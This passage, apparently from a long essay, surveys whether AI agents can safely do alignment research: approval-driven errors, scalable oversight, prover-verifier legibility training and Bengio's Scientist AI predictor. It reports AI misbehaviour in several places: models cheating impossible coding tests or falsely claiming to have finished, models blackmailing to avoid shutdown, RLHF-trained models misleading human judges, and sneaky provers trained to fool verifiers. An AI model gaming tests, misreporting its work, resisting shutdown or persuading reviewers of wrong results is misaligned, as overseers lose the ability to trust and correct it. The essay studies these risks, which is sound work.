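This hasn't happened yet, partly because explanations are useful to the agents themselves. Wen and colleagues compare their agents with evolutionary search, which treats each idea as a black box and keeps or drops it according to its score. If an idea fails because training becomes numerically unstable, evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training logs, find the fault, change a setting and try again. Wen and colleagues think the agents' approach is the one to develop. If they are right, even a search that selects only by score will favour agents that understand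 something about why things work.

But what helps the agent doesn't necessarily help a human reader. Complicated ideas don't always score higher, either. Wen and colleagues remark that an elegant method for estimating which labels are correct might do worse than simply training a model on its own answers. An outcome reward doesn't measure legibility, so how readable the winning methods are depends on which methods happen to score highest.

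### What approval selects for

Developers could add human approval to the reward. But human judgement is systematically flawed on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues think that training on approval for these tasks makes research look correct to the people who judge it, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they don't notice.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 wrong calculations and 100 tests that were a poor guide to the behaviour that mattered. If reviewers catch 95 of the wrong calculations and 20 of the poor tests, then 5 wrong calculations and 80 poor tests get through. Ordinary peer review also misses some kinds of error more often than others. But an agent trained on the reviewers' verdicts gets a strong signal to stop miscalculating and a weak one to choose better tests. If poor tests make for more impressive papers, training may encourage them.

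Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that already look like this, including mathematical proofs that are compelling but false, and reports that oversell incomplete work. They also cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures are weak evidence about research that people can't check, because people were able to check these results. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. They worry that this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and that people will also have more trouble noticing it on harder tasks.

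The damage could spread when agents start to design the measures as well as the methods. People invented PGR, the measure in the April study, and agents then tried to raise it. If an agent proposes the next measure and reviewers miss a flaw in it, every later method optimised against that measure will be affected by the flaw.

### Mistakes people would not make

Reviewers learn what to check from the mistakes that they and their coworkers make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make different mistakes. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can infer the test's purpose, which makes the result hard to interpret. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

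This mistake is easy to fix, and anyone who has read about it will now check file names. But the same leak can take subtler forms. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so a model might detect that another model wrote the test even if the test doesn't state it. A careful reviewer could find nothing wrong, because the clues would mean nothing to her.

The tricks in the April study are decent evidence for both sides, since nobody foresaw them but people recognised them on sight. An unfamiliar mistake is much less dangerous if someone can tell it is a mistake just by looking at it.

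### Arguments built on concepts people lack

The last of these mechanisms would remove that option. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the alignment of very capable systems may depend on arguments people cannot follow, because the arguments use new concepts or rely on rules of thumb that the agent learned from patterns in vast amounts of data.

The second possibility resembles the intuition that human researchers develop. New doctoral students mostly do explicit work, such as calculations and experiments that follow from earlier papers. Established researchers also have a sense of which projects will succeed, though they often can't say where it comes from. An agent that runs many papers' worth of experiments in a week might develop an intuition that no person shares. Its developers would then have to choose between following hunches that nobody can examine and giving up some of the speed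 that made the agent attractive.

People may be able to check research even when it relies on new concepts. Carlsmith gives the example of relativity, an enormous conceptual change that other physicists could evaluate through its mathematics and predictions, even if they couldn't have invented it. People could evaluate an agent's unfamiliar concept in a similar way if it led to predictions they could safely test. This would be harder if the concept were mainly used to argue that an untested system is safe.

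Bowkis and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and examples, but they don't measure whether people miss more errors in agents' research than in human research. They say only that this could be the case. Their reasoning about approval seems the strongest part because it assumes only that reviewers have consistent blind spots and that training uses the reviewers' verdicts.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

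The main reason for optimism is that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. A proof that took years to find may take a day to check. Most office work relies on managers and clients usually being able to tell whether delegated work is right without redoing it. Wen and colleagues found the same with their agents' methods.

There is also an argument that recognising good ideas has to be easier than inventing them. It appears in a reply to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), an essay by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who doubts that outsourcing will work. Otherwise, the reply argues, someone who had really solved alignment could not convince others any more easily than someone with a wrong solution. Public argument would be more or less useless in every field, and it doesn't seem to be. Carlsmith similarly argues that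 anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment unaided is already assuming that people would recognise a solution when they saw one.

Leike adds in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't have to check a superintelligence's work. They only need to build a system that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People can understand the work of a researcher at that level. If people could have worked out how to align something much smarter, this system could too, and faster. On this view, arguments that no person can follow come later, when a trusted successor can deal with them.

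Leike also lists ways to compensate for agents with poor judgement. Developers could let the agents try many things and filter the findings afterwards, have them replicate the most interesting results many times, or write down a standard for good research and keep refining it until it is hard to exploit. AI systems can also do some of the checking. At Anthropic, Claude already does most of the reading of transcripts of other models' behaviour.

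His essay gives some evidence that the methods themselves may stay simple. Several models from early 2025 were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and Leike reports that such behaviour has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another case, his team found an understandable cause for much of a model's tendency to notice when it was being tested, which was a single dataset. After they removed it, the model noticed tests less often and behaved better, as they had wanted.

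This argument is good for the near future but weaker as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues, because most of the mechanisms they describe don't require a system smarter than people. An agent can be about as good as a human researcher overall and still make mistakes no human would make, or learn to please reviewers who overlook some kinds of errors.

The comparison with proofs is also imperfect because any error in a proof is on the page, whereas the flaw in a misleading experiment is often an omission, such as a rival explanation that nobody considered or a test that nobody ran. The reviewer has to come up with the missing explanation or test, which is a kind of inventing. Anyone can follow the 2023 sycophancy technique in a few minutes, but noticing that the model might simply have learned to skip introductions takes some thought. Checking is still easier than inventing the whole technique,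 but by a smaller margin than in mathematics.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) also suggests that grading research might be only slightly easier than generating it. Its example is 2021, when people were confused about the competing views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known thinkers in the field. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. If specialists can't agree about each other's work, it is hard to apply the standard "as good as the best human experts."

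### How far AI can help with the checking

AI systems can help people evaluate work that they could not evaluate alone, an approach called scalable oversight. One technique breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. The hope is that debate will narrow the dispute over a false claim to one weak point that the person can see.

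Carlsmith illustrates the limits of human evaluation with a crowd of ordinary online workers who have to evaluate a new result in string theory. They probably couldn't do it even if the job were split into small pieces or they listened to AI systems debate the result. Human string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate a result from a system far beyond them. He thinks humans have a much better chance of evaluating research at the level of top human experts, which is all he and Leike are asking for at first.

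Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement. A reviewer may have to decide, for instance, how much she can infer from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model about whether the next agent is scheming. If she gets that wrong, every assessment that cites the experiment could be wrong too. Breaking up the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is hard when the pieces of evidence share assumptions.

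Length could also be a problem. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth imagines future systems that reason at such length that the record of their thinking resembles the paperwork of an entire society. No person could read much of it, and spot checks would not help much because each passage would depend on so much context. An AI system could summarise the record, but producing an accurate summary would itself be a hard research problem. The record might also be a poor guide to what the systems actually bring about, just as a charity's staff can endlessly discuss reducing poverty without reducing any.

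Researchers can find out how much AI assistance helps without waiting for superhuman systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only specialists can judge. The specialists supply the right answers, and researchers measure how much closer non-specialists get to those answers with help from an AI. Carlsmith suggests a version in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent results that developers had kept out of its training data. For conceptual work, where right answers are scarce, he suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps those people do better.

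One reason to expect progress is that companies also want AI systems to design products and look for cures for cancer, which will require judging work that has no simple score. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he notes that the solutions might arrive too late, after AI companies have already automated most of their own research. Mistakes in other research also do less harm than mistakes in alignment research, since a company can try again if bad research ruins a training run.

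### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Most judgements of research mix two kinds of evaluation, which Carlsmith calls output-focused and process-focused. In his example of a string theory textbook, output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to understand its claims, while process-focused evaluation means asking which professors wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

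Suppose a detective hears a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect named Bob. She believes him partly because the story is consistent and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence, because she could no longer assume that inventing it was beyond him.

The same reasoning applies to the short papers that agents wrote about their methods in the August study. A human researcher needs effort to give a coherent account of why a method should work, so the account is some evidence that she has thought it through. A language model can produce such an account in seconds for almost any method, including one that doesn't work. Readers who give an agent's account as much weight as a colleague's are therefore giving it too much.

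Reviewers of human research also tend to have good evidence that the researcher was trying to get things right. Carlsmith describes an employer whose checks would catch accidental bugs in an employee's code but not bugs the employee had hidden. Those checks are good enough if the employer has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Such evidence is harder to get for AI agents, so reviewers have to rely more on scrutinizing the work itself.

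Developers can collect some evidence about the process. For example, people might be able to evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. Developers could then train a model at level 1 and test it at level 2. If it does well, there is some reason to trust it at level 3. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour in this way could be very powerful, provided the model isn't deliberately manipulating the results. Developers can also try to read the model's reasoning or its internal activity to see what it is aiming at.

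Bowkis and colleagues are less sure that skills learned on easy alignment tasks will carry over to hard ones. They consider a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at the similar-looking task of designing new experiments on honesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model has learned to predict something else, and good predictions won't reveal this. Someone would have to judge the new experiments to know whether the skill carried over, and this is what people needed help with.

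### Work that looks fine at first glance

Wentworth thinks both kinds of evaluation are likely to fail for a more ordinary reason. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he describes what he considers the typical failure. A company asks its AI to solve alignment for much more capable systems. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't right. Nobody can safely test the work on the systems it is meant for. The company concludes that it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

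Wentworth's scenario involves no deception, so evidence that the AI isn't scheming would not help. An honest AI can still be wrong, and in one version someone checks for scheming and correctly finds none. In another, the AI is mildly sycophantic and comes up with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. In a third, the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal or supply evidence for it, and they get arguments that sound good but contain subtle holes. Wentworth expects this because arguments that convince a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than a real solution, so a search will tend to find them first.

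In an earlier essay, Wentworth explains why the company wouldn't notice. The essay begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see why this is impossible. He thinks that people who outsource alignment research will be in the client's position, not knowing what to ask for or what a good answer looks like. Worse, they won't be able to tell that they have failed, so they can't use the usual approach of seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

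Experts reviewing for Kirgis and colleagues rejected both of the agents' papers, which is slight evidence against the most pessimistic reading. But these experts knew the questions far too well to resemble Wentworth's client. Wentworth's own account allows for this, since he thinks the best remedy is a client who knows more and expects partial knowledge to help in proportion. He also thinks better interfaces could add a lot, but only if their designers are experts in alignment or work closely with one, because otherwise they won't know which misunderstandings to guard against.

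The disagreement between Wentworth and the optimists therefore depends heavily on how much the reviewers understand. Wentworth thinks current alignment teams understand too little about aligning much smarter systems. Leike's plan requires only that they understand research at their own level. Both could be correct. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether the company sticks to work its reviewers can judge or moves on to the harder problem because the results look good.

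### Training for legibility

If outcome rewards make work harder to follow, developers could also reward clarity. Wen and colleagues suggest "legibility training" as the answer to alien science, but they didn't try it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment along these lines. It reports that a model trained only to reach correct answers can become harder to follow, and it uses a game to counteract this.

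The game has three roles, all played by language models. A small model, the verifier, reads a solution to a problem and predicts whether it is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. In each round of training, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then the provers learn to convince the improved verifier. The verifier trains on their solutions in the next round.

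Without the sneaky prover, the verifier would see only accidental mistakes and might come to rely on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone. A helpful prover could then get its solutions accepted by imitating those signs. Because the sneaky prover exploits such weaknesses, the verifier has to rely on features that are hard to fake. This should push the helpful prover towards solutions that a limited reader can check.

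During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. No human had taken part in the game, so a small model seems to be a usable stand-in for a hurried person. This is useful because human attention is scarce, while a small model can read as many solutions as the training requires.

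The model trained for legibility was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Some loss is to be expected, since even a good solution gets no reward if the verifier can't follow it. In alignment, a developer would have to decide how much performance to give up for a technique that people can check, and a competitor who didn't care about checking could keep that performance.

A larger obstacle to using this game for alignment research is that every part of it depends on knowing which solutions are correct. The verifier needs the right answers to learn from, and the provers' rewards depend on them too. This is fine for tasks with clear answers, but there is no answer key for whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion, and if there were, people would not need the game. Developers could train an agent to be legible on tasks with known answers and hope that it stays legible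 on other tasks, but they would then face the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, of knowing whether it did.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

An alternative to legibility training is to teach people to understand the AI's work as it is, and chess offers an encouraging example. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that the best human players lacked, and whether those players could learn them.

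The researchers looked for each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from weaker lines it had considered. Many such directions would be useless to a person, so they kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another network on example positions and checked whether it got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did.

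Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better than they had on the first set.

This is close to the kind of test that the Anthropic studies lacked. The players had to predict AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, which takes more understanding than following its moves afterwards. But there were only four players, all among the best in the world at the game, and some of their improvement may have come from learning to expect odd-looking answers. Players may also be able to find the right move without being able to explain it.

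The study also had a major advantage that alignment research mostly lacks, which is that every chess game has a clear result. AlphaZero had won many games, so the grandmasters could treat its moves as correct before they understood them, and then work out why they were good. Anyone could also have tested whether a concept was useful by applying it in a game.

Some alignment research does have something similar. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" problems, the main question is whether a clear measure, such as the rate of reward hacking or PGR, has improved. For methods of this kind, a developer could plausibly copy the chess study by identifying the idea behind a successful method, showing researchers some cases, and testing whether they can predict the results in new ones. The conceptual research that worries Carlsmith most has no such results to predict.

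A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in revenue, or in the production of chips and electricity, while assessments of alignment always depend on human judgement, which may be faulty. That seems too strong for alignment research as a whole, since researchers can measure plenty of bad behaviour directly, but it is closer to the truth for an overall safety assessment. If an agent uses unfamiliar concepts to argue that its successor is safe, it has no record of won games to support the argument. People would have to judge whether the concepts are any good while still learning them.

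### Clear, convincing and wrong

In the prover-verifier experiment, the training that made correct solutions easier to recognise also made wrong solutions better at fooling people. As training went on, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This is unsurprising, because Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that were convincing, but it means that a solution can have the qualities that persuade a reader and still be wrong.

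Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's computer programs, or its answers to questions about a long text, were correct. After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

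Bowkis and colleagues predict this effect, which appeared here on tasks where researchers knew the right answers and could count the errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not generalize to this case. That fits Wentworth's warning that a check for scheming can find nothing even when the work is wrong.

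The people in this experiment were in a hurry, and alignment researchers would presumably take longer over a result that mattered. But they would also face harder questions and have no answer key to show them how often they had been fooled. So a developer needs to know how often people accept an agent's bad research, as well as whether they find its research clear and judge its good research correctly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, which another team, with its own AI assistance, then tries to catch.

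## Would a predictor keep the understanding with humans?

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' research to mislead reviewers, partly because training on approval favours whatever reviewers like. The predictor plan would remove that pressure. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training Scientist AI only to give the probabilities that the evidence supports, with no reward for answers that please people or techniques that work. People would then question its answers, as scientists do when they review each other's papers, and draw their own conclusions.

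People can get an honest answer without understanding why it's true, though. Most people who use a weather forecast couldn't say why it will rain. Whether a predictor gives alignment researchers more than a forecast depends on what they can learn by questioning it.

### How Scientist AI would reach an answer

The design has two parts, a world model that proposes theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. A theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language, each true or false, joined by cause and effect. A theory of the 2023 sycophancy result might be that the training taught the model to separate truth from the user's opinion, which causes it to reject false sums that the user endorses.

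Working with statements lets the system put a probability on a chain of argument:

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B).

If each of the three factors is 90%, the whole chain has a probability of about 73%, and a reader can look for the weakest step. Ordinary language models assign probabilities to words rather than to the truth of claims, so they can give a high probability to a false claim that somebody is likely to write.

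The world model keeps many theories in play at once. It weighs a theory *T* against the data *D* by

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*).

A theory's weight after we see the data (the posterior) is proportional to its weight beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the data if the theory is true (the likelihood). The prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory, so shorter theories start with more weight. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and ends up with more weight only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable as the rival does.

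To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*), summed over all theories *T*.

The predictor averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to those with better support. If two equally good theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, the answer reflects both, whereas ordinary training might settle on one arbitrarily. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from invented cases supplied by the world model. More computing power should bring the approximation closer to the exact answer.

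The system also has to separate facts from claims. The 2025 proposal already treats a statement's truth as one possible cause of someone writing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to make this distinction when they prepare the training data. If a paper claims that a training method makes models honest, the data record only that the paper makes this claim. The system has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Developers enter only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs as facts. This would suit alignment research because the field is so divided.

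The 2026 design also includes an "Explainer", which proposes a small set of statements relevant to a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, repeats this for several sets and averages the results. It can then return the statements along with the averaged probability, like a sketch of a proof.

### Questioning an answer step by step

Bengio and colleagues say that humans must understand why the system produces an answer, and they call this a core safety requirement. Their system would first give a summary. A person could then ask it to justify any part of the summary, and then to justify that justification.

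Suppose a researcher has trained a small model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. The small model now lies less, and she wants to know whether the training would also work on a model ten times larger. (The numbers in this example are invented, and a real system would consider far more than three theories.)

1. **The question.** The researcher decides what counts as success. After the training, the larger model should lie at most half as often as before, in conversations unlike the ones it trained on. She also supplies the results from the small model. The predictor has no part in this step, and if her measure of lying is poor, it will not fix the measure for her.
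2. **The probability.** The predictor returns 57%.
3. **The causes.** The researcher asks what lies behind the number. The predictor returns three theories with their weights, shown in the table below.
4. **The evidence.** The researcher asks why the "familiar format" theory has as much as 30% of the weight. The predictor points to a pattern in the data: the small model improved less on prompts that lacked the usual opening. The researcher looks up the test records and confirms the pattern.
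5. **The counterfactual.** The researcher asks what the probability would be if the training prompts came in many different formats. The predictor keeps the weights as they are, because the evidence has not changed, and recalculates what each theory predicts. The answer rises to 72%.
6. **The test.** The researcher decides to try the small model on an unfamiliar format before paying for a large training run. The "familiar format" theory gives it a 20% chance of staying honest, and the other two give it 90%. She runs the test and the model lies. The predictor updates the weights, which puts "familiar format" at 77% and lowers the original answer from 57% to 32%. The researcher decides to rewrite the training data.

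| Theory | Weight | Chance of success | Chance with varied formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General honesty: the model learns to say what it believes under pressure | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Familiar format: the model learns to be honest only when a prompt looks like the training | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Different causes: the larger model lies for reasons the small one never had | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 57% | 72% |

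By the end, the researcher can say why the method might fail and in what circumstances. A colleague who stopped after the second step would have only a number, and her own judgement might also weaken. But even the first researcher got all three theories from the predictor, and without its help she may not be able to predict how well a different method will work.

She also depends on the small model being informative about the large one. The 2026 design requires predictions about the future to reuse causal mechanisms that past data constrain. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, but if the larger model can recognise a test and no earlier model could, the past data may contain little about the mechanism that matters most. An honest predictor would then give an uncertain answer, and asking it more questions would not reduce the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems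 leave open whether the data contain enough information to assess the relevant hazards.

Some of her questions might go unanswered. A guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Alignment researchers often ask how a model could deceive people or evade a test, and a good explanation could also help someone build a model that does so.

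### Who designs the experiments?

The researcher in the example thought of the test herself. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the machine proposes theories that fit the data, then experiments that would help to tell those theories apart. Humans perform or simulate the experiments, and the results become part of the data for the next round.

The machine looks for experiments with a high information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the theories:

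gain(*E*) = H(*T*) − average of H(*T* | outcome of *E*).

H is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In the worked example, it starts at about 1.49 bits, and the test with the unfamiliar format would reduce it by 0.35 bits on average. If all three theories made the same prediction about an experiment, running it would not reduce H.

Calculating the gain exactly for every possible experiment would take too long, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to estimate it. To simulate each training example, the system samples an experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts, then compares how likely the outcome is under that theory with how likely it is overall. A second network learns to propose experiments with high estimated gain.

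This may be a good way to do science without an agent, but it leaves people with less of the reasoning than the dialogue did. If they only carry out experiments the machine has chosen, they are closer to laboratory technicians than to the people in charge. The formula also measures the system's uncertainty, not the researcher's. The experiment that would teach her most might be one whose result the machine can already predict, so the machine would not suggest it.

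### Short theories and readable theories

The main reason given for thinking that people could follow the system's theories is that it favours short ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that human science also favours concise causal explanations, so a system with the same preference should tend to produce theories that people can read.

Their own example of the game of Go shows why this may not be enough. The nine rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Someone who knows only the rules can't say why a professional's move is good. Similarly, a researcher might understand every statement in a theory about deception but be unable to work out what it implies for a larger model. She needs those implications to foresee where a technique will fail.

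The best reply is that the system also favours theories that take little computation to use. Quantum physics in principle covers all of biology, but nobody can calculate a cell's behaviour from it. A system with limited computing power would therefore give more weight to chemical theories for large molecules and to biological theories for living things. People find these middle-level theories useful for much the same reason. A theory of why a model lies might also refer to habits and beliefs, because calculating with billions of parameters would take too much computation.

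There is also some protection against the system using familiar words with strange meanings. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues argued that a statement with a hidden meaning would fit badly with its paraphrases, translations and contradictions across the data. The system would need extra bits to account for the mismatch, so the prior would give the hidden meaning a lower probability.

These replies seem fairly strong for subjects where people already have good theories. They are weaker elsewhere, because the limit on computing power applies to the machine, and a calculation that takes it a second might take a person years. Where human scientists have found no theory and have fitted a neural network to the data instead, the 2025 proposal allows the world model to do the same and include a specialised network's parameters in its theory. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort, but the system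 may well need it often when the subject is the behaviour of large language models.

Developers might want to train the explanations to be readable, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their prover-verifier game. But the 2026 design forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer, because such signals could teach the system to influence people. Rewarding explanations that users understood would seem to break this rule. Perhaps a small model could judge the explanations instead, as it did in the game, because then no real person's reaction would affect the training.

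### One number, many reasons

One person can easily understand three theories, but a predictor's answer to a real question might average over thousands, each with a small share of the weight. A researcher who asked for the reason would get a sample of those theories, and a handful of unrelated reasons would not explain the answer well.

Knowing several theories is often better than believing one. A reader who knows both rival explanations of the 2023 sycophancy result understands it better than one who is certain of either, because she knows what to test. With the predictor, she could also assume that one theory is false and see how much the answer changes. When no theory has much support, the answer will be scattered, and she can correctly conclude that nobody understands the technique yet.

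This reply works less well when the theories agree on the answer. Suppose twenty equally weighted theories each give a technique a 95% chance of success, but for different reasons. The average is also 95%, and a developer might sensibly go ahead. But each reason would stop holding in different circumstances, so the developer can't tell from the average where the technique will fail. The researcher could ask about particular circumstances one at a time, but she would have to think of the right ones.

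### The network underneath

The theories may be readable, but the inference machine is a neural network. Bengio and colleagues accept that its quick, intuitive answer, which is often the more precise one, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare it to the intuition of a physicist who may know the laws of flowing water but in daily life predicts how water will move without being able to explain how she does it.

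If so, an explanation from the predictor could resemble the mini-papers in Anthropic's August study, which gave sensible reasons for a method but played no part in its score. The 2026 design is meant to prevent this. When the system reasons through the Explainer, it computes the final number from the probabilities of the stated reasons, so changing the reasons can change the answer. A rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion makes the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. If this worked as described, it would be an advantage over an agent's write-up, which has no such connection to its result. The advantage wouldn't apply when the network answers without the Explainer.

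A reader can ask why a statement has a probability of 80%, get further statements in reply, and ask about those. Eventually the only answer left is that the network estimated the probability. Human experts run out of reasons too, but their colleagues have had similar training and can often tell a sound hunch from an odd one.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements, which no question would bring out. Their safety argument doesn't require fully solving this problem, because they consider harms that would take many coordinated errors, and they expect such patterns to be rare. A researcher who wants to understand a technique has less protection, because even one belief missing from the explanation could be the one she needed to know about.

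### Choosing the best of ten thousand

People using a predictor could also end up with a method they don't understand, even if no agent is involved. Suppose a team uses software to generate 10,000 variants of an honesty training method, asks the predictor how likely each one is to work, and adopts the variant with the highest probability. Humans chose the question and made the decision, but they selected the method through a large search and know as little about why it works as they would if an agent had given it to them.

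This is close to how the system is supposed to work. LawZero is the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched to build the system, and an overview on its research page describes Scientist AI as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator. The designers want the creative part to sit in separate code that people can audit, and the 2026 paper requires that code to select among outputs by explicit criteria. But "take the variant with the highest probability" is an explicit criterion, and an auditor could approve it without learning anything about the variant it selects.

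Picking the variant with the highest rating can also make the prediction less accurate, because the network only approximates the weighted average. If it computed the average exactly, a method rated 90% would have a 90% chance of success, given the predictor's theories and data, however the team had found it. Now suppose that the exact average is 60% for all 10,000 variants, and that the network's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest rating will then be about 79%. The team will have picked the variant that the network overrated most, and may take the high rating as a sign of quality.

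Bengio and colleagues warn that when a world model is overconfident, a search can find "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality. Averaging over theories should help, because it makes the system less likely to rely entirely on one wrong theory, but it doesn't remove the network's own errors. The 2026 paper argues that the share of questions answered confidently but wrongly shrinks toward zero as training continues, but a search for the highest score is well suited to finding the mistakes that remain.

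The best defence of the predictor plan is that the team can still investigate the winning variant. It can ask why the variant won, try counterfactuals and run a test, as the researcher did in the worked example. It could also read the explanations of the top twenty variants and adopt one only if a reviewer can use its explanation to predict a new result. Based on what Chen and colleagues found about complexity, choosing a simpler method might not reduce performance much.

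All of this takes time, however, and the plan doesn't require anyone to do it. If reading an explanation properly takes half a day, reading twenty takes two working weeks, while accepting the top score takes a minute. A team that looks only at the score has the same problem under either plan, and one that reads the explanations is better off with a predictor only if the predictor's explanations are more reliable than an agent's.

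### Older plans that leave the reasoning to people

Scientist AI is one in a line of proposals that restrict what the machine does so that people still make the judgements. These proposals differ a good deal in what people learn.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). A tool finds the action that would best serve some purpose, shows people the result in a form they can inspect, and leaves the action to them. Google Maps finds a route but doesn't drive the car. The user learns which option the tool rates highest and, if the display is good, how the alternatives compare. But many people follow such directions for years without learning their way around the city. Because a tool searches for the best option, it also has the selection problem from the start.

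"Microscope AI" would teach people more. The idea comes from Chris Olah, and Evan Hubinger set it out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a network to predict some body of data, then look inside it to find out what it has learned, rather than acting on its outputs. People can then use that knowledge without the network. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts came close to this, and their improvement on new positions suggests that it can work.

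A microscope might reveal beliefs that Scientist AI could not put into words. But it needs much better tools, because researchers would have to read the network directly instead of asking it questions. They would also have to find concepts that people can learn, as the chess researchers did.

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes under the name janus, proposes keeping a human researcher involved in every step. She writes with a language model not trained as a chatbot, using software that shows many different continuations as branches of a tree. She directs the work by picking a branch, editing it and continuing from there. She learns how the model tends to behave and may have ideas she would otherwise have missed. She has also read the whole argument, because she chose each step.

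But the model in this arrangement continues the text as a person might, without estimating whether it is true, so the writer has only her own judgement to protect her from a persuasive mistake. Scientist AI is meant to supply that estimate by separating claims from facts. With a predictor, however, a person can easily adopt a conclusion without reading the argument for it, which is much harder to do under Cyborgism.

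### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, a few months after the original proposal. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation will use the C$300 million to hire researchers and secure the computing power it needs to work at scale.

The 2026 paper is its most detailed account of the design so far, and it concerns safety more than explanation. Its main theorem states that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most

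*C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, summarises the result as an extremely small chance under clearly stated conditions. The authors argue that both quantities should be small, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Even if both are small, users could still be baffled by a predictor that is quite safe.

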